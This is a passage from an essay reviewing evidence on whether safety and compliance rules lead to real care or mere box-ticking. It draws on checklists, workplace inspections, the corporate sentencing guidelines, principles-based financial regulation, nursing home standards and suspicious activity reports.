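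Ontario's surgical teams may have ticked the checklist's boxes without doing the checks, much as construction workers filled in their Take 5 cards before reaching the job. There is no clear evidence that the forms made either group less careful. Ontario's complication rate for day surgery rose after hospitals introduced the checklist, but the researchers used administrative records, which are a poor measure of complications, and nobody has shown that the checklist distracted surgeons.

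### Inspections chosen by lot

Checklists are rules that a team applies to itself. The best evidence on rules that outsiders enforce comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. It found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

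The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, which inspections give firms no new reason to record. Injury logs can make an inspection look as if it caused injuries, because inspectors often find that a firm's log is incomplete and tell it to keep better records. Levine (2012) testified to a House subcommittee that there was evidence the improvement lasted at least five years.

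The study was not quite a randomized trial. The researchers did not know the exact pool of firms the agency had drawn from, so they had to build their own comparison group, and inspectors had some discretion over which visits to make. A US Department of Labor review therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate".

A later study of a federal inspection program used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a 3% reduction in injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, narrowly short of statistical significance. That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected anyway within three years. Johnson, Levine and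 Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied the same program and estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Inspections probably do reduce injuries, but the estimated size of the reduction depends a good deal on the method.

Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect. This only partly supports Meehl's argument, because they compared the model with random selection among workplaces with bad injury records, not with the judgment of an experienced inspector.

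These findings count against the claim that enforcing safety rules mainly produces paperwork. They do not show how inspections work. A visit may lead a firm to fix a violation, teach it something or remind its managers that people get hurt. The findings are also compatible with the Woolworths trial, which removed only the company's own procedures. Inspectors enforce the law, so a firm could benefit from their visits and still have a head office that demands too many forms. The California firms were also small, with 34 employees on average, so few of them probably had much of a compliance function.

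### What the defenders concede

A checklist covers hazards that somebody already knows about. Checking that a patient has had an antibiotic will not alert anyone to a contaminated batch of the drug. Measures of success can also miss hazards. The inspection studies counted ordinary injuries, which are common enough to compare, but a firm can reduce falls and cuts without reducing its risk of an explosion.

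Defenders of rules also accept that a check works only if someone carries it out, so Hopkins wants regulators to have the skill and staff to inspect. Before the Texas City explosion, OSHA had made fewer detailed inspections of plants like the refinery there than expected. Glavan and Palaneeswaran report that it was short of qualified inspectors and had concluded that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing. When OSHA audited the refinery after the explosion, it found more than 300 violations.

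## The view that compliance programs are built for courts and regulators

Some legal scholars and sociologists think that companies design their compliance programs mainly for courts and regulators. A judge deciding how harshly to punish a company for a bribe that an employee paid three years ago has much less to go on than a safety inspector who can test a relief valve. The company's lawyers will show her a code of conduct, training records and the number of an ethics hotline. If this view is right, a program can help a company in court without preventing anything.

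### Krawiec on cosmetic compliance

Under American federal criminal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in its service. Many areas of law reduce a company's liability if it had an "effective" compliance program. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec found such rules in environmental, tort, employment discrimination, corporate, securities and health care law. She argued that these rules rest on the assumption that compliance programs reduce misconduct, and that little evidence supports it. Programs may largely serve what Krawiec called a "window-dressing function", making the company look respectable to the market and reducing its liability in court.

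Much like Power's auditors, prosecutors can check a system more easily than its results. A company that intends to keep paying bribes can buy the same training course as an honest company.

Krawiec also pointed out that legislators and agencies leave the word "effective" vague, and that lawyers, consultants and in-house compliance staff fill in the details. These people get more work if companies believe the legal danger is large and an elaborate program will protect them. She expected that, as a result, companies would spend heavily on programs that may not work, and that deterrence would be too weak because guilty companies would escape the full penalty.

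There is still a good argument for giving companies credit for compliance programs. Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company which looks for crimes among its own staff may produce the evidence that convicts it. If the penalty is the same whether or not the company looked, it may prefer not to look. A lower penalty for companies that police themselves removes this problem if courts can tell real policing from an imitation, which Krawiec doubted.

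### How judges came to rely on policies and procedures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman tried to explain why judges accept such programs. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to show that they had obeyed it. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by setting up grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. As these became common, people in business came to think that a law-abiding employer has them, and judges later agreed. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the employers the law is supposed to regulate influence what counts as obeying it.

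In two decisions in 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some claims that a supervisor had sexually harassed an employee. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available to her. A written policy with a complaint procedure is an obvious first step toward showing reasonable care. It takes more work to find out whether employees trust the procedure or suffer for using it.

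*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), by Krieger, Edelman and Rachel Best, analyzed a representative sample of federal judicial opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the presence of compliance structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining their quality. Causation may partly run the other way, since a judge who already finds an employee's case weak might mention the employer's policy as a further reason to reject it.

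Edelman's work also contains some evidence of displaced judgment, which Krawiec's argument does not require. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), she, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints inside employers. The handlers tended to treat the complaints as personality clashes or poor management. This may have helped calm individual disputes, but it meant that an employer could receive several reports of discrimination by the same manager and record them all as communication problems.

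### What a program is worth at sentencing

The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, in force since November 1991, quantify the credit. A judge first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from it, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The judge then calculates a culpability score. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's current manual, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), every organization starts with 5 points. The judge adds points for aggravating facts, such as obstruction of the investigation or participation by senior people, and subtracts 3 if the organization had an effective compliance and ethics program at the time of the offense. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the judge multiplies the base fine by both to get the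 recommended range.

For a base fine of $10 million, the results are as follows.

| Circumstances | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program and no other adjustment | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |
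| No program, but prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |
| At least 5,000 employees, a senior executive took part, no credits | 10 | 2.00 to 4.00 | $20 million to $40 million |

The program alone reduces both ends of the range by 60%. But a company that starts with 5 points and promptly reports its own crime can reach the lowest range without any program. It has to discover the crime first, and a good program would help with that.

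The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raised the amounts in the base fine table for inflation, so a $10 million base fine will correspond to offense level 27 instead of 28. The new table applies to offenses committed from November 1, 2026.

To qualify as effective, a program needs written standards, board oversight, training, monitoring, a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation, and consistent discipline. The company must also periodically assess its risks and adjust the program. Under the manual, failure to prevent the offense does not necessarily make a program ineffective. This is sensible, since no company with thousands of employees can prevent every crime.

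A company could produce documents for most of this list, but it is harder to keep the credit with documents alone. A company that unreasonably delays reporting an offense gets no credit for its program. It usually also gets none if a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. To get credit despite such involvement, the company must show that the people running the program report directly to the board, that none of them was involved, that the program detected the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, and that the company promptly told the authorities.

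The risk assessment the guidelines require covers only criminal conduct. A chemical company could therefore earn full credit for its program even if nobody running it had considered a lawful but dangerous way of storing solvent.

Courts rarely grant the sentencing credit for an effective compliance program. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, count 4,946 organizations sentenced over about 30 years, of which 11 received the credit. In fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, courts sentenced 110 organizations, applied the fine guidelines to 36 and gave the credit to one.

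Grilli and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the sentenced organizations had no compliance program. The Commission takes this as a sign that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecution. The figure is weak evidence, because 70.4% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal program whether or not they break the law. Large companies with programs often reach an agreement with prosecutors instead of being convicted, so they don't appear in these statistics. That would also help explain why none of the 36 organizations in 2025 received credit for reporting its own offense.

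These figures count against one version of Krawiec's complaint. If judges were reducing sentences for cosmetic compliance programs, many more organizations would have received reductions. A company has far more to gain from a compliance program earlier, when a prosecutor decides whether to charge it.

### How prosecutors try to identify paper programs

The U.S. Department of Justice has long told its prosecutors to find out whether a compliance program exists only on paper. Its Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three basic questions: Did the company design the program well? Does it apply the program in good faith, with enough resources and authority? Does the program work in practice?

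The more specific questions are the useful ones. Prosecutors may ask, for example, whether compliance concerns ever led the company to stop or change a deal, and how it measures what employees learned from training. Under the 2024 revision, they also compare the resources and technology available to compliance staff with those elsewhere in the company (KPMG, 2024). A trading firm that analyzes prices by the millisecond but tracks possible bribes in a spreadsheet would do badly here.

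Faking a record of canceled deals is harder than writing a code of conduct. Still, prosecutors usually look at a program after it has missed something, and they learn about it largely from the company's own lawyers, who can choose which canceled deals to present. The Department's questions are also public, so consultants can turn them into a checklist. Companies could then prepare good answers without asking whether the program prevents anything, which is the problem the guidance was meant to solve.

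The 2024 guidance was still in use in 2026, according to the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance, but the rewards for companies changed. On March 10, 2026, the Department announced a single policy for all corporate criminal matters, replacing those of its separate divisions and local U.S. attorneys. Under this policy, companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much smaller penalties, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

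A company may narrowly fail to qualify, perhaps because its report did not count as voluntary. If it cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, it can still normally expect an agreement not to prosecute and a penalty 50% to 75% lower, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. The Department still expects companies to analyze the root causes of misconduct and run effective compliance programs based on their risks, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

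This policy should favor programs that detect misconduct, since a company cannot report a crime it has not noticed. But the Department also says it will not impose a monitor on a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully. A monitor is an outsider who checks, usually for several years, whether a company is carrying out the reforms it promised. Without one, prosecutors depend more on the company's own account of whether the new program works. A company also gains nothing from the policy if its program has prevented crimes so well that it has none to report.

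### Whether programs reduce misconduct

Researchers can seldom observe misconduct directly, so they count the violations that somebody found. A good compliance program leads to more being found. Suppose a company has 100 violations a year and discovers 10. It then introduces a program that cuts violations to 50, and it discovers 30 of those. Recorded violations have tripled even though actual violations fell by half. A rise in a bank's reports of suspicious transactions is ambiguous for the same reason.

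Selection also biases simple comparisons between companies with and without compliance programs. Programs look less effective than they are when companies adopt them after being caught by prosecutors, and more effective when the companies adopting them were already careful. Such comparisons cannot show which bias is larger.

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers tested the assumption behind the sentencing guidelines in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002). They surveyed large American companies about their ethics codes, communication about ethics, ethics training and use of ethics in personnel decisions, and compared the answers with violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more developed programs did not have fewer violations. The researchers suggested that the programs might be window dressing.

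The study benefited from using government safety records, because a company's internal auditors do not decide what an OSHA inspector finds. But it could not separate the effect of a program from the reasons for adopting it. It was also a severe test for a general ethics program, since a course on conflicts of interest might reduce bribery without affecting whether saws have guards.

Parker and Nielsen's *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009) uses a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to examine programs for complying with competition and consumer protection law. Businesses that had the formal parts of a compliance system, such as written policies and training, tended to manage compliance somewhat better in practice. Management's commitment to compliance, its oversight and planning, and the resources available mattered at least as much.

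That result is more encouraging, but Parker and Nielsen asked companies how they managed compliance and did not count violations. A respondent who wants the company to look good can exaggerate both its system and its everyday practice, which would make the two appear related. The same doubt applies to the finding about management.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly avoided several of these problems in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), a study of programs to increase diversity among managers. They asked 708 private workplaces when they had adopted various measures, and combined the answers with annual reports to the federal government on the race and sex of employees from 1971 to 2002. This let them compare each workplace before and after it adopted a measure. Detection bias is also much less of a concern, because an employer's program has no obvious effect on how accurately anyone can count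 its managers.

Diversity training and rating managers on diversity did the least to increase the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains followed measures that made somebody responsible for results, such as a diversity committee, a dedicated staff member or an affirmative action plan with goals. These shares only indirectly measure whether employers obeyed the law, since they can change for reasons other than discrimination.

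A later study by Dobbin and Kalev, *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), used data from 805 companies over 32 years. The share of women in management fell after companies introduced harassment grievance procedures, and after training that told all employees what behavior was forbidden. It rose after training that taught managers to notice trouble and intervene. The study used this measure because harassed women often leave, so it too is indirect. If the result is right, the grievance procedures that help an employer defend itself in court may be among the less useful things it can do for its employees.

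### What companies measure instead

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School and Hui Chen, who had advised the Justice Department on evaluating programs, argue in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that most companies do not know whether their programs work because they measure the wrong things. Companies count how many employees completed a course, much as Ontario's hospitals counted completed surgical checklists. A completion rate of 99% might satisfy an auditor, but employees could reach it by clicking through the slides without reading them. Chen and Soltes want companies to measure whether each part of a program achieves its purpose, for instance by testing whether people who took a course on gifts handle gifts differently afterwards.

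For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Soltes contacted the hotlines of a large sample of companies with inquiries about possible misconduct. Most responded, but at about a fifth he met some obstacle that would have made it harder for a real employee to report. An outsider who checked only whether a company had a hotline would have missed these obstacles. A board or a regulator could repeat the test with few resources.

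A hotline that works can make a company look worse because it brings in more complaints. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined records from a large hotline provider that served more than a thousand American public companies. Companies whose employees made more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller penalties. On average, more reports seem to have meant that employees were willing to speak up and managers could fix problems early. The study did not assign hotlines at random, so good management may explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. Even so, a board that treats a low number of complaints as proof of good conduct is probably mistaken.

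In *Compliance Management Systems*, Coglianese and Nash (2021) reviewed the wider research, including work on the environment and workplace safety. They found evidence that companies with certain kinds of systems have fewer violations and manage risks better, but that the effects are rather modest. They also concluded that a system needs suitable managers and a suitable organizational culture. Their verdict is more favorable than Krawiec's in 2003, when she had fewer studies to draw on. It still does not support the large discount that the sentencing guidelines offer in principle, although courts have granted that discount much more sparingly.

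### Whether someone is accountable for results

Defenders of compliance programs can reply that an average mixes real programs with imitations. If one of five companies gives a senior person responsibility for results and the other four buy a training course, a study of all five could find very little effect even though the first company's program works well. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's research, raises a similar question about when symbolic structures might be effective.

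This reply risks being circular, because anyone can defend compliance programs against the evidence by saying that the ones that failed were not real. To test the reply, researchers have to identify accountability before they look at the results.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly were able to do this because, in any given year, a workplace either had a diversity committee or a responsible member of staff or it did not. They found that training, evaluations, networking and mentoring all worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible. The study supports the reply well but also narrows it, because rating each manager on diversity is a form of accountability too, and it achieved little by itself. Accountability seems to help more when following up is somebody's job.

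The other studies fit less closely. Parker and Nielsen's finding about management oversight supports the same conclusion, but it relies on companies' descriptions of themselves. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers included personnel practices in their measure of an ethics program and still found no benefit, though an ethics criterion in a performance review is very different from making one person answerable for injuries. And an employer that creates a diversity committee may have a new chief executive who cares about diversity, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the committee.

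Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly also found that some programs had stronger effects among employers subject to federal affirmative action requirements, who typically put a manager in charge of compliance. Those employers had to satisfy the government to keep their federal contracts, so a program built for a regulator need not be cosmetic. Its effect may depend on whether the regulator wants to see documents or results.

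A large company could test this by first giving compliance officers in randomly chosen offices the power to stop deals. The Norwegian hospitals did something similar when they introduced the surgical checklist to their specialties in random order. The company's lawyers might advise against the experiment because a prosecutor could later ask for the results.

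## Whether broad principles prevent box-ticking better than detailed rules

A regulator who wants stockbrokers to carry out customers' orders promptly can set a rule, which tells brokers what to do in stated circumstances, such as executing every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. She can instead set a principle, which gives brokers a goal and leaves the means to them, such as paying due regard to customers' interests and treating them fairly. *Principles-based regulation* relies mainly on broad principles. Its supporters hope that firms will then think about their customers instead of ticking boxes.

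### What each version can do

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) uses this example to compare the two approaches. Like BP's fixed distance for trailers, a one-day limit is easy to check and hard to dispute, so a firm's compliance officer can use it to refuse a trader's request. But a broker could avoid the limit by combining several small orders into one large one, and some customers would do better if the broker took longer than a day.

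The regulator could add definitions and exceptions to deal with such cases. Black, a law professor, thinks this helps only up to a point, because each addition creates new gaps and may contradict something else in the rulebook. In her view, a duty is certain when firms and the regulator understand it the same way, and very precise wording can make that shared understanding harder to reach.

A principle can also cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Five Citigroup traders in London wrote a program that sent sell orders to many European bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They had broken no detailed rule, because no rule-maker had foreseen the strategy. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in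 profit. The FSA relied on two principles requiring firms to take due care and manage their risks adequately.

The disadvantage of broad principles is that a firm may not learn what they require until the regulator punishes it. An earlier British regulator took no action over firms' sales of personal pensions for years, then ordered the firms to review those sales. Critics accused it of reinterpreting its requirements after the fact.

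### How a principle becomes a checklist

The FSA's Treating Customers Fairly program began with a one-sentence duty to treat customers fairly. A bank selling insurance alongside its loans could not tell from that sentence how much commission was too much. The FSA might read the duty differently than the bank did, so firms asked for guidance.

The FSA published six goals, case studies and examples of good and poor practice, and its officials gave many speeches. Compliance officers and lawyers searched each speech for hints of a new expectation. An example of good practice is not legally binding, but a firm is more likely to have to explain itself if it departs from the example than if it copies it.

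Examiners can narrow a principle further. Those who visit many firms want to treat them alike and can't reason from scratch each time, so they settle on a rule of thumb. For example, the written rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify how much of a company's stock had to be open to the public, but according to Black, the Exchange expected at least 10% in practice.

Consultants then spread the accepted answers from firm to firm. Black found large accounting firms and small specialists selling systems and training for Treating Customers Fairly, and she reports anecdotes of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought ever more expensive compliance models. Because consultants sell similar systems to many clients, firms can end up with much the same documents, and a manager may fill one in without ever asking whether his own customers got a fair deal.

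Black had no detailed research on what happened inside firms, so her account of consultants' influence is partly inference. She treats the tendency toward uniform or overcautious behavior as one of seven paradoxes, in which a feature that should make principles work better can have the opposite effect.

| Paradox | What principles can do | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | State a duty in general terms | Officials adopt a specific reading that outsiders may not know |
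| Communication | Explain the purpose of a duty in plain language | So much guidance appears that firms can't tell what the regulator wants |
| Compliance | Let firms choose their own methods | Firms play safe or copy one another |
| Enforcement | Let regulators act against new kinds of misconduct | Weak enforcement destroys the principles' credibility, and harsh enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules |
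| Internal management | Give compliance staff a larger role | Weak compliance departments can't cope with it |
| Ethics | Encourage firms to ask what is right | Firms work out what they can get away with |
| Trust | Build trust between firms and regulators | Principles fail unless some trust already exists |

The ethical paradox is the closest to defensive compliance. A firm that cannot be sure how the regulator will read a principle has to estimate how likely its own reading is to be wrong and what the consequences would be. Breaking the duty then becomes an option the firm can weigh against those consequences. It may think hard about this without considering its customers at all. Black adds that detailed rules do not prevent such calculations.

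### The FSA before and after 2008

The FSA never relied on principles alone. Its handbook still ran to several thousand pages in 2008, and some of its cuts only moved the detail elsewhere. It cut its money laundering rules to two pages, for example, but firms then relied on guidance from an industry group.

After the run on Northern Rock in September 2007, a parliamentary committee concluded that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had systematically failed in its duty to supervise the bank. This failure is a poor test of principles-based regulation, because the committee criticized how the FSA had assessed the bank's risks, and a regulator with more detailed rules could have made the same mistake. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles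 Based Regulation*, wrote that the financial crisis had badly damaged the approach's reputation, but that detailed rules had not done much better.

The FSA still used its principles afterwards. Banks had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which many did not need or could not claim on. When the FSA told banks how to handle complaints about these sales, the British Bankers' Association argued in court that the FSA could not use broad principles to demand more than its specific sales rules required. The High Court rejected the argument in 2011. If the FSA had only had detailed rules, banks would have had a better chance of defending sales that followed them but treated customers unfairly.

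### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over consumer protection when Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013, has since made a more ambitious attempt with its Consumer Duty. The duty has applied to products on sale since July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must monitor those outcomes and report on them to their boards every year.

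Firms soon asked the FCA to publish examples of good practice more often, according to its *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024). The FCA reviewed the first board reports from 180 firms and issued examples that it said were not intended to be prescriptive. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026) describes later examples, which concern how well customers understand what firms tell them. The FCA said that these created no new requirements but that firms should use them to assess their own approach. A cautious compliance officer will see little difference between that expectation and a requirement.

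*Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review by the FCA, found that some firms' monitoring systems were not clearly focused on customer outcomes or the risk of harm, according to Panayi's *FCA's Consumer Duty review finds weak focus on customer outcomes*. The law firm CMS summarizes similar findings about products and services in its *FCA Review*. Some firms produced routine reports without using them to look for emerging problems, and some could not show that their changes had helped customers. So even under a duty written entirely about outcomes, firms can produce reports that do little to improve those outcomes.

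The FCA also sees benefits. In *FCA year 2 Consumer Duty Board reports*, Pearson, its head of consumer policy, writes that good reports have led firms to design better products and communicate more clearly. Both the praise and the criticism come from the regulator that wrote the Duty. Because the Duty took effect for all the firms it covers at the same time, there is no obvious comparison group for measuring whether customers suffer less harm. The examples are also becoming more important to firms. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty* (2026) says the FCA intends its findings on monitoring to support future supervision, so firms can expect examiners to ask about them.

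### Thirty-one standards and a thousand regulations

The strongest evidence for broad standards comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and state requirements brought the total to over a thousand for most American inspectors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) write in *The Politics of Legalism* that they had expected the Australian standards to be too vague for inspectors to apply consistently, but that their research with Toni Makkai and other colleagues changed their minds.

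The researchers tested consistency by sending an independent rater into each of 50 Australian homes during an official inspection. The rater and the official team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and separately judged whether the home met each one, needed to take action or needed to take urgent action. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total ratings was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, the rater and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes before they discussed their ratings.

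American studies found much less agreement between inspection teams. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams cited 437 violations between them and agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the regulations the first team had. Agreement was highest, at 58% of violations, in a study where both teams were in the home together.

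These figures exaggerate the gap because the Australian ones measure agreement on all verdicts, while the American ones count only violations. Suppose two teams check a home against 500 regulations, and each cites 20 violations, 8 of which are on both lists. Both teams cited only a quarter of the 32 different violations, but they gave the same verdict on 95% of the regulations. However, Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that Australian raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

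A result from within Wisconsin also supports them. Pairs of professionals who rated homes on just 11 criteria were fairly consistent, with a coefficient of 0.78. Their ratings later proved almost unrelated to the number of violations government inspectors cited.

The researchers base their explanation for the difference on 103 inspections they watched in the two countries. An Australian team could keep all 31 standards in mind, discuss the evidence on each one, and had to give the home's managers reasons for every rating. American inspectors could not do this with a thousand regulations. They tended to notice a problem first and then look for a regulation to cite, and the team leader would mark the remaining regulations "met" without reading them. One team marked all the dietary standards "met" because the food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. It planned to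 bring in a dietician later, and she found many violations.

Detailed instructions also discouraged inspectors from following up what they saw. In a New York study, one inspector was supposed to check a patient's bedsore only in the records. She watched the staff treat the patient and said the care was poor, which the evaluators counted as an error. Homes also learned the instructions, so if inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number.

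Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge a serious weakness in the Australian inspections, which is that two inspectors can agree and both miss the same problem. American inspectors systematically checked whether nurses gave the right drugs and often found error rates of 10% or more. The initial Australian visits did not reveal such rates. A detailed procedure was better at finding this hazard because a resident may not know she took the wrong pill. The researchers also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states applied the standards differently.

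### Haldane's case for simple rules

In their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued for banking rules that are both few and precise. The title comes from the observation that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations that describe its flight. It only has to run so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

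They criticized international bank capital rules. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. A risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. If the bank's models count its assets at a quarter of their value on average, its risk-weighted ratio is 16%, although its capital and assets are the same. According to a speech published by the BIS, the use of banks' own models raised the number of risk weights at a large bank from five to hundreds or more.

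According to a Bank of England summary (2012), Haldane argued that complex rules take a lot of work to understand, can predict badly when data are scarce and may cause defensive behavior. Banking Day's *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane* describes his evidence, a sample of 100 large banks at the end of 2006, 37 of which later needed public aid. Simple measures of capital were better than risk-weighted ones at predicting which banks would get into trouble.

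*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) developed the comparison, and a later version of the study found that simple indicators often did better at predicting failures of large banks in the crisis. Aikman and his colleagues also ran simulations, in which simple methods were more likely to do better when data were limited and extreme losses were relatively common. But simple ratios are not always better. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the ratios' predictive power varied from bank to bank.

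A measure that predicts well may also stop predicting well once banks have to meet it. A leverage ratio counts a government bond and a speculative loan the same way, so a bank bound only by this ratio has a reason to choose the loan. VoxEU's *Why supervisors should continue measuring financial risks* defends risk-adjusted requirements by comparing them to seawalls, which are built higher where the danger justifies the cost.

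Haldane objected to complexity, but his evidence does not favor broad principles, because a leverage ratio is as precise as BP's 350-foot rule for trailers. His evidence is compatible with the nursing home study, in which the number of standards mattered as much as their vagueness. Banks and nursing homes need differently worded standards because anyone with a bank's accounts can calculate its leverage ratio, but an inspector has to talk to residents to find out whether a home respects their dignity.

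### Wording, enforcement and skill

The wording of rules matters less than the debate suggests. According to research that Black cites, Britain and the United States had almost identical accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of the American energy company Enron, but applied them differently. British Columbia's securities regulator wrote a principles-based law that never took effect, then supervised firms under the existing rules in much the way it had planned to under the new law.

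Inspectors' skill does not explain the nursing home results either. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought American inspectors were more competent than most business inspectors they had seen, but the system made their job impossible. Skill matters more inside firms, where compliance staff applying a principle must make judgments that a detailed rule would have made unnecessary. In a survey that Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.

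On this evidence, enforcement probably matters most. Firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves if a regulator punishes every honest misreading, and under either system they will produce documents if examiners ask for them. The Australian inspectors asked what residents experienced and had to explain their ratings, which made it harder to mark a standard "met" without thinking. This conclusion is tentative because Australia changed its standards and inspections together, and no study here varied enforcement alone.

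The best approach also depends on the firm. Negotiating over a principle works well with a firm that understands its duties and wants to meet them. With a firm that doesn't, an inspector is better off pointing to a rule that sets the size of fire doors. Black therefore recommends combining principles with detailed rules in particular areas. For ships, this could mean a fixed rule requiring one lifeboat place per person aboard and a general duty to make sure the crew can get everyone off.

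## Whether fear of penalties buries the useful suspicious activity reports

American banks that suspect a transaction involves crime must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes the reports available to investigators. A bank may pay millions of dollars in penalties for failing to report a launderer, but none for reporting an honest customer. This may lead to *defensive filing*, in which banks send in so many weak reports to protect themselves that investigators can no longer pick out the strong ones.

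### From an alert to a report

Banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000, so launderers break large deposits into smaller ones. The government introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996 to deal with such tricks. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), by the economist Előd Takáts, explains that the government left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers would have no definition to work around and banks would have to keep learning how laundering is done.

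Suppose a bank's software raises an alert about four cash deposits of $9,500 made to a restaurant's account in one week. An analyst looks at the restaurant's history and may ask branch staff what they know about the owner. If she decides that the owner had a good week, she closes the alert and writes a short note saying why. Otherwise she writes a report describing what looks wrong, a senior colleague approves it, and the bank files it. Perhaps a year later, an examiner from the bank's regulator pulls a sample of closed alerts and asks the bank to defend them.

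Filing is the safe choice for the analyst. FinCEN once estimated that a SAR takes half an hour to three hours to complete, and Takáts notes that nobody penalizes a bank for a report that turns out mistaken. The law also forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed, so the restaurant's owner will probably never find out and complain. But if the police later discover that the restaurant was a front, the analyst's note will show that she saw the deposits and didn't report them. She can't point to a rule in her defense, because the official examination manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

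Even so, banks reported only about 4% of the alerts their systems generated, according to a 2018 survey cited in *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues. Some banks may set their software to raise alerts readily, in which case that 4% could still include many weak reports. But analysts evidently close most alerts without reporting them, despite the risk to themselves.

### The "crying wolf" model

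In Takáts's formal model of this problem, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and get a signal that is usually right but never certain. The bank can't fit everything it knows into a short form, so the agency learns only whether the bank reported the transaction. The agency then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report. Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so the agency can't spare a bank that made a reasonable mistake.

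Once the bank has examined a transaction, it reports when

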